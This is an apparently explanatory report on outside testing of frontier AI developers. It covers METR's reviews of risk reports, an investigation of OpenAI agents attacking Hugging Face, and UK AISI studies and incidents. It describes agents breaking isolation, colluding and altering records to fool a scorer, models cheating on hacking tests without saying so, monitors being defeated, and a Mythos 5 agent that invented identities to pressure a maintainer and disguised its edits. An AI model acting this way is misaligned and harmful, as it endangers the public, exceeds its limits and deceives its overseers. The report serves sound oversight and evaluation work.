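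OpenAI already required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, so its own internal process could explain the later decision. The outside findings may still have led the company to take these behaviours more seriously.

OpenAI also gave reasons other than an evaluator's report for an earlier change of pace. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, and an incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI responded with new safeguards, including monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. That is a much larger recurring overhead than that of any change a developer has attributed to an outside test.

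### Grading the evidence

The table grades each case by what changed and who describes the change. The outside evaluators' role is "clear" when a named finding led to a specific response, "shared" when the developer says it had found the same thing itself, and "unknown" when no public account connects an outside finding to the decision.

| Case | What changed | Who says so | Outside role |
|---|---|---|---|
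| gpt-oss-120b, three reviewers, 2025 | The test and its write-up | OpenAI on all three reviewers; METR on its own recommendations | Clear |
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI, 2025 | A safeguard, after release | OpenAI, with a general endorsement from NIST | Clear |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, UK AISI, 2025 | Safeguards, from prototype to launch | OpenAI, with a general endorsement from the UK AI Security Institute | Clear |
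| Anthropic's classifiers, both institutes, 2025 | Safeguards, including a redesign | Anthropic, with general endorsements from both institutes | Clear |
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI, 2026 | A safeguard | OpenAI; UK AISI could not verify the final version | Clear, but the repair is unconfirmed |
| Early Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research, 2025 | The model's training, before release | Anthropic | Shared |
| GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope actions, UK AISI, 2026 | Nothing known | – | Unknown |
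| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Timing and safeguards | OpenAI, citing preliminary evidence and an incident | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The release, restricted | Anthropic, citing hacking ability | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The release, shelved | OpenAI, citing internal tests | Unknown |

Evidence that outside testing influences developers is weaker for more expensive decisions. Every clear case concerns a test or a safeguard, which a developer can usually improve without delaying its launch. Outsiders may also have influenced whether and when models were released, but nobody has documented it. Governments have tried to influence these decisions more directly. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the US administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

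### Why influence is hard to prove

Showing that an outside finding changed a decision requires knowing what the developer would have done without it. This is hard to establish because developers run many of the same tests themselves, often earlier and with better access. When Anthropic says it had already seen what Apollo found, outsiders can't check the dates, and any company would prefer to say it found its own problem first.

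An outside finding can matter even when the developer already knows about the problem. A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch has a stronger case if an independent group has reached the same conclusion in writing. Such arguments happen in meetings and rarely appear in a system card. Apollo's blunt wording may have helped someone inside Anthropic win time for the extra training, or it may have made no difference.

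Confidentiality hides successes as well as failures. A detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers, so companies have good reason to describe their repairs vaguely and months later. Nondisclosure agreements prevent evaluators from adding the details. Delays are even harder to see, because developers seldom announce launch dates far in advance. If an evaluator's private warning delayed a model by three weeks, the public would see only the launch. Outsiders know that OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-6.1 Astra because the company confirmed it and newspapers reported the intended date.

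Public accounts of outside testing are probably too flattering. Companies look responsible when they report that government experts tested their products and helped improve them. The institutes need to persuade ministers and officials that voluntary testing is worth the money, and they need the companies to keep inviting them back. In September 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned a flaw that it had decided not to fix. There may have been none, but readers who see only a dozen fixes cannot work out what share of the findings led to action.

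OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations it received on gpt-oss. It published the total number and explained why it had turned down some of the urgent ones. METR then published its own assessment of OpenAI's response and disagreed with OpenAI about one item. OpenAI had to approve METR's text, so the assessment was not fully independent, but it gave readers a second account to compare with OpenAI's.

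Public records of findings and repairs may also miss influence that comes before any test. A developer that expects UK AISI to attack its safeguards has a reason to repair the obvious weaknesses first. UK AISI would then find less, and its report would make the testing look less useful than it was. The same happens with any inspection that people know is coming.

Better records would still settle some of these questions. A developer could publish the date and severity of each finding, how it responded, and whether the evaluator had tested the final version, while leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. OpenAI published its list for gpt-oss with the model, so this kind of disclosure does not always have to come after launch.

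## Outside reviews of companies' risk reports and incidents

Before releasing a model or using it internally, a developer has to decide that the risk is acceptable, and test results are only part of that decision. In 2025 Anthropic began writing out the rest of its reasoning in risk reports and asking METR to look for flaws in it. METR has since assessed four companies together and investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI. Anthropic rewrote parts of its reports in response, and OpenAI handed over more evidence, but no public account links this work to a change in any model's release.

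### How METR reviews a risk report

In a risk report, the developer breaks the statement that risk is low into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. METR reads the unredacted text and other internal documents, questions staff, and asks for more evidence where a claim looks weak. For its first review, it also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

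METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each claim on whether the evidence is clear and reasonably complete, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. METR can therefore accept a conclusion while finding the argument for it poor. METR calls an objection minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant objection creates real doubt about a particular claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical objection probably affects the main conclusion.

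METR also reviews what the company plans to remove from the public version. It considers what kind of material would be removed, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighs the public's interest in reading the material, and whether any of it matters to a disagreement between METR and the company.

This method depends on companies answering honestly. In 2025 METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions METR expected to rely on most and asked the company to confirm them. Anthropic responded, but METR could not publish the responses. METR has acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer that was trying to game the review.

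### Agreement on sabotage risk in October 2025

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for requirements that its safety policy might later impose, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already on sale. Sabotage here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions and contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code to help a future model or distorting decisions inside a major government.

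Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim, mostly agreed with the other two, and accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low.

METR mainly objected that Anthropic relied too heavily on the model's written reasoning. A model might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing the goal down. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, given its limited abilities and what METR knew of earlier models. METR also had a minor objection to Anthropic citing the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as a sign that it could not carry out complicated plans. METR considered this barely any evidence, since a model that is easy to trick may still be a competent programmer.

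Anthropic revised its report several times during the review. An earlier version of METR's text listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic probably dealt with more of the original ones than the drop in the totals. METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. The public report then disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, and gave some details of how Opus 4.1 differed.

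The review clearly improved the report, but it came months after Anthropic had released both models. It also supported Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, so it gave the company no reason to withdraw either model.

### Weaker arguments in 2026

METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with more reservations than before. Anthropic relied on an alignment assessment, which tests whether the model misbehaves. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It considered several of Anthropic's smaller claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

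METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6. A review of the same report before the launch might have reached a less reassuring conclusion.

The first version of Anthropic's report was dated 11 February, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed both and expected the public report to adopt the changes. It recommended that people read its review of the February version. Directing readers to the review of the original prevents a company from using a late correction to make its first argument look better than it was.

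METR (2026) was much more critical in May. It concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had also found in its own research that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work.

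Even with a better survey, the argument would still have had a gap. Anthropic had considered the danger of a model that fully automated research, but AI could substantially speed up research, and add to the risk, well before that point.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that METR agreed with its conclusion, even though METR had rejected the company's argument.

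Anthropic again prepared revisions, which METR expected to see in the public report. METR also recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and more use of leading indicators, which are measurements that might show early on that progress is speeding up. By August, Anthropic's private risk report contained at least one leading indicator detailed enough for METR to calculate a rate of acceleration, though Anthropic may have planned to include it anyway.

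### The early warning threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, was less reassuring. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products.

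Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's structure, could have requested an outside review of this report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the Trust had not done so. METR eventually reviewed the section on automated research as part of a larger project inside Anthropic.

METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for dramatically accelerated progress. Overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation rather than something like faster growth in computing power.

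The disagreement was smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic's private estimate was already just below two, although Brinsa reports that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Any realistic measurement of research speed has an error range that extends well above and below two, so setting the threshold at exactly two leaves a company a lot of room to decide when it has reached that threshold.

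Anthropic's public position did change. In August it said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In early November, shortly before METR published, it wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic had probably seen METR's findings by then, because it had to decide what to redact. The findings may have influenced the wording, but the change is not good evidence that they did. Anthropic had also seen its own models improve for another three months, and lawyers drafting such a filing have good reason to mention a risk early.

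### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The larger project was METR's eleven-week assessment of AI research and development at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR used staffing figures and employee surveys as well as the training data and interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares how fast the score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, or roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Other ways of analysing the data give quite different answers.

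| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark progress, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark progress, range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark progress, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

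METR offered two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own data the better guide to its progress. Which explanation is right matters because 1.4 would be well short of Anthropic's threshold.

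METR also used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy, which refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much. METR used the average rate over the 19 months ending in October 2025. If AI was already helping by 2025, that baseline was too fast and METR's estimate of the acceleration was too low. If Anthropic had an earlier stretch of unusually quick progress, the baseline was too slow and the estimate too high.

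METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Taken literally, it means that without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate, instead of the 1.9 times in the main estimate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but it thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI, so outsiders cannot assess the 80% figure.

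The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and METR's other work has found that models are much weaker at open-ended tasks. So a company could double its progress on the index without doubling its progress towards a model that does good research by itself. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding may matter more for the future than the 1.9 figure, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

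One reason to take the assessment seriously is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own estimates were closer, at about 1.7 in the system card for one of its Haiku models, rising to 1.9 with the addition of recent internal models.

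### From faster progress to faster researchers

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, its researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, used a simple model to estimate how much more.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently the company uses that power. Suppose growth in each used to contribute equally to progress. If progress becomes twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast, because half the old rate plus three times the other half equals twice the old rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

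Researchers find efficiency improvements by having ideas and testing them, so they need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the model is:

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, tripling the speed of discovery takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

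The agreement between those two numbers is weaker support than it looks. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May partly because people judge such things badly, and Cotra's result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same arithmetic, assuming equal contributions, gives a labour speed-up of about threefold before any adjustment for harder ideas. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

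METR's assessment came during a public argument about the pace of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that on 12 September, a month into METR's work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. They considered METR's findings significant because most information about AI and its risks had come from the companies. METR published its results too late to prompt Amodei's appeal, but they gave people outside Anthropic a better reason to believe that the concern behind it was real.

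### Why METR began assessing whole companies

METR had decided by November 2025 to assess each developer "as an entity" instead of focusing on one model at a time. In its progress report that month, METR said it would combine these assessments into regular public judgements of whether the industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI. It planned to use evidence of real-world effects, tests of the most advanced models, forecasts and information from the companies.

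Tests tied to a model's launch miss much of this risk, because companies also use models internally. Companies usually apply protections, such as monitoring and limits on what agents can access, across several models at once. An evaluator who examines one model before launch may therefore learn a lot about what it can do, but little about whether anyone at the company would notice if it misbehaved.

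METR first tried the new approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company start operating without its permission or control.

The report examines an agent's means, motive and opportunity. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, explains that means are the harmful actions an agent could take and motive is why it might try them. Opportunity depends largely on the company's defences. Separating these helps a company see what to fix, because better monitoring can remove the opportunity even if nobody knows how to remove the motive.

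The models had all three at every company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, but only for starting "minimal rogue deployments". Starting a small deployment is much easier than keeping it running once people look for it. A METR researcher defeated Anthropic's monitors with modest effort in a test described in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), but METR judged that doing so would be very hard for current models.

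This approach makes it harder to influence a particular decision. A pre-launch test comes shortly before a company decides whether to release the model, while a report on a month of internal activity, published in May, has no such deadline. The companies could also leave the pilot without announcing it, so a worrying result might never have reached the public. The assessment is more useful to governments, which need to know whether the whole industry has a problem, and to company staff who want money and time for better monitoring.

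### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

A few weeks after METR published the pilot, agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, behaved in the way METR had worried about. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but many found ways to communicate. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

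OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They read the agents' messages and reasoning, spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and reconstructed what had happened. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, six of them similar to those METR had recently proposed for such cases. OpenAI added the question about the benchmark.

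| Question | METR's preliminary answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What instructions did they have? | To break into a target program using one specified flaw and no other method |
| What happened, and when? | Agents set up their main message board on 8 July, attacked Hugging Face in force on 11 July and mostly stopped on 12 July |
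| How did they reason? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help the group find a way to cheat |
| Did they hide their actions? | At least 20% showed interest in altering their records, and about 7% did so on a small scale, to fool the scorer |
| Did they work together? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into as instructed, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat |

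METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch the previous month, but OpenAI said the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for production, so no pre-deployment test would have covered it. This is a strong argument for assessing companies instead of releases.

The investigation resembles an air crash inquiry, in which investigators secure the records, establish the sequence of events, interview the people involved and publish what they find. A good air crash inquiry also explains why the safeguards failed and recommends changes. METR had agreed not to consider the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat, so it could describe what the agents did in great detail but not judge why OpenAI had not stopped them sooner.

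METR also could not investigate how the agents had learned to behave this way in training, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a pattern. OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and UK AISI has reported unauthorised behaviour by agents in its own hacking tests. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. Agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

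The investigators could not use the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data. METR could not rule out that agents had falsified records without being detected, or had changed message board entries after they were posted. It thought both were unlikely to have affected the data much.

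METR's use of AI to read the evidence was a more unusual weakness. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to rely for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and once failed to state that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A person could not have read the material in six days, so without AI the investigation would have had to be much longer or much shallower.

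METR's criticism improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out in a draft that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a broader set of 1,196 records, some of which were also in the first set. METR then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors and found that agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

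*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings, but METR had not seen the account and did not check its claims. Anyone who treated the two reports as one verified account would have wrongly assumed that METR had vouched for OpenAI's version.

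OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, so METR paraphrased others. METR said the only redactions that mattered to its conclusions were those it noted in the text. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some choices in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

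A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested making it compulsory for serious incidents. METR considered the investigation an excellent precedent. It probably was one for openness, since OpenAI could have kept outsiders away entirely. But the next company to have such an incident can still refuse an investigation, or allow one and exclude questions of its choosing.

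## The UK AI Security Institute

METR had to accept OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation because it had no legal right to investigate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body, but it also needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. It has a large budget and a direct route to ministers and security agencies. But in the summer of 2026, agents it was testing attacked real people, and in September the White House asked American developers to withhold their new models from it.

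### A government body without legal powers

The British government set up the institute within its science department in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its research would inform policy in Britain and internationally. UK AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. It now has more than 100, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a budget of £66 million a year. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

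The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and said the new name reflected a closer focus on security threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Security had been part of the institute's remit from the start, and its other work continued after the change. It has since published research on fraud and AI-generated child abuse material, as well as on whether chatbots misinform voters and how the wording of a question affects how much a model flatters the user.

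The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Parliament would have to legislate to change this. For now, the institute relies on voluntary arrangements, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind that was expanded in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft that began in May 2026.

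### What it produces and who reads it

The institute gives developers private reports on their models and safeguards, and these reports led OpenAI and Anthropic to make the repairs described earlier. It also briefs ministers and security agencies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's findings as part of day-to-day work with companies, national security partners and other countries. Outsiders cannot read the briefings, so it is hard to tell how much difference they make.

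The Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, combined two years of test results to show a wider audience of officials and the public how fast models were improving. In 2023, according to UK AISI, models could do hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%. These figures went out of date within months, because in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. A report like this can help a minister decide whether a problem deserves money or legislation, but a developer cannot use it to judge whether an upcoming model is safe to release.

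Other evaluators are the main users of Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests, which it released in April 2024. An evaluator can use Inspect to write prompts, give a model tools, hold a multi-turn conversation and have another model grade the answers. The institute later added isolated environments for testing agents and a tool for analysing transcripts of what they did. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook covering more of its own systems, written for anyone from a single researcher running a first test to an organisation "building their own AISI".

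Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. This influence is less visible than a warning about a particular model, but it may last longer. Shared software makes it cheaper to start an evaluation body and easier for a second team to repeat a test. But a flaw in Inspect could affect many evaluators' results at once.

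### How often models cheated on hacking tests

The institute also publishes its own research, including *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), which reports how often five models broke the rules of its hacking tests. The models had to find a hidden flag under rules that limited what they could attack, and nobody prompted them to cheat. The paper counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either outside the scope of the task or forbidden by the rules.

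An AI monitor read the full record of each run and flagged cheating. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases people had found by hand. It probably still missed some cheating, so the institute treats the cheating rates as minimums. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates, each based on 475 runs.

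| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

Every model cheated, as the headlines reported, but overall they cheated in only about one run in nine. The differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and the institute concluded that how a developer trains a model probably matters as much as how capable the model is.

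Models often searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software in case it leaked the answer. When the researchers asked them afterwards, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been confusion about the rules. Reading the models' reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating, because they often cheated without writing anything about it. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

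An evaluator therefore has to check what a model did instead of asking it. UK AISI has people review transcripts for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them, though reviewers could have missed some. The reviews also take time, and evaluators have little of it when a developer is about to launch.

The most alarming case in the study involved a test that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept working on it and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage, and the institute later strengthened its systems.

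### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Another July 2026 study, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates that models anyone can download trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they can no longer screen conversations or ban users.

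The researchers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. Eighteen tasks suited people with technical skills but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 practitioners and eight experts. The researchers also ran each model ten times on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

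| Measure | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Simulated network | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a full-length run on the network (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | about $46 | about $1.19 |

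The headline figure fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was more than seven months behind on the simulated network. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Its simulated networks also have no defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. However, the researchers made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so they probably underestimated them slightly.

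Security teams can use the estimate to judge how long they have to prepare. If the delay stayed the same, an open model would match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November 2026. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models released before the April jump, and the institute warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat that jump. Kimi K3, an open model from July, still trailed the leading American closed models in a preliminary assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart.

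### Agents that attacked real people

A week after publishing the cheating study, the institute found that agents in another hacking test had gone much further. The test compared two simulated networks, using 122 runs across seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. The instructions named the target networks and put several systems off limits, according to OpenAI, but they did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

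On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They discovered that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

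AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the open-source project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to make them or their AI coding tools run malicious code. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

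The institute found no resulting harm to anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful, not because a technical barrier prevented it. It could not be certain whether the agents understood they were dealing with real people or thought the interactions were part of the test.

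Part of the cause was a mistake in the instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In other runs, the agent behaved the same way despite having everything it needed to solve the task properly. The cheating study had already described an unsolvable task that led a persistent model to use an outside internet service. The institute had responded by protecting its own systems, but this time the agents targeted members of the public. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

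### The pause and the new protections

The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised three changes before restarting them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made all three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, and could resume most testing that week.

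Evaluators must now justify giving an agent internet access, and they have finer control over what it can reach. New monitoring can flag or block forbidden actions during a test. The institute also redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and added checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. However, restricting an agent's internet access makes it less like a real attacker, so the test may underestimate what a criminal could do with the same model.

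The institute's highest-risk tests stopped for about two months, a long time when developers release new models every few weeks. Anthropic's own precautions would have interrupted some of this work anyway. Reuters reported on 31 August that the company had paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, after three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and other systems during security evaluations. Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misconfigured environment at a third party. The institute continued other work during its pause, and on 28 September it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks.

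### What the incident did to the institute's standing

An evaluator that asks for a powerful model with its protections switched off has to show that it can contain that model, and the institute had failed to do so in a test it designed itself. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough". Whitehouse was speaking about AI in general, but the institute had relied on after-the-fact detection alone. According to the legal news service Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models.

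The institute's openness probably limited the damage. It briefed the NCSC on the day of the discovery, and by 5 August it had published its findings, including a 35-page technical report on its own mistakes. It publicly discussed its failures of monitoring and test design, whereas OpenAI had kept the effectiveness of its safeguards out of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In October the institute published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

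The institute also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out the scope. METR is well qualified, but it has received some funding from the institute, so its review would not be fully independent.

British officials do not seem to have lost confidence in the institute. The NCSC helped rebuild its test environment, and in October the government gave it a leading role in a new effort to improve developers' safety practices. The effect on developers is harder to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the institute on its investigation but within two months had a separate reason to withhold their models.

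### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. According to Stan, the official added that the developers are American and that the US government had handled each new frontier model this way.

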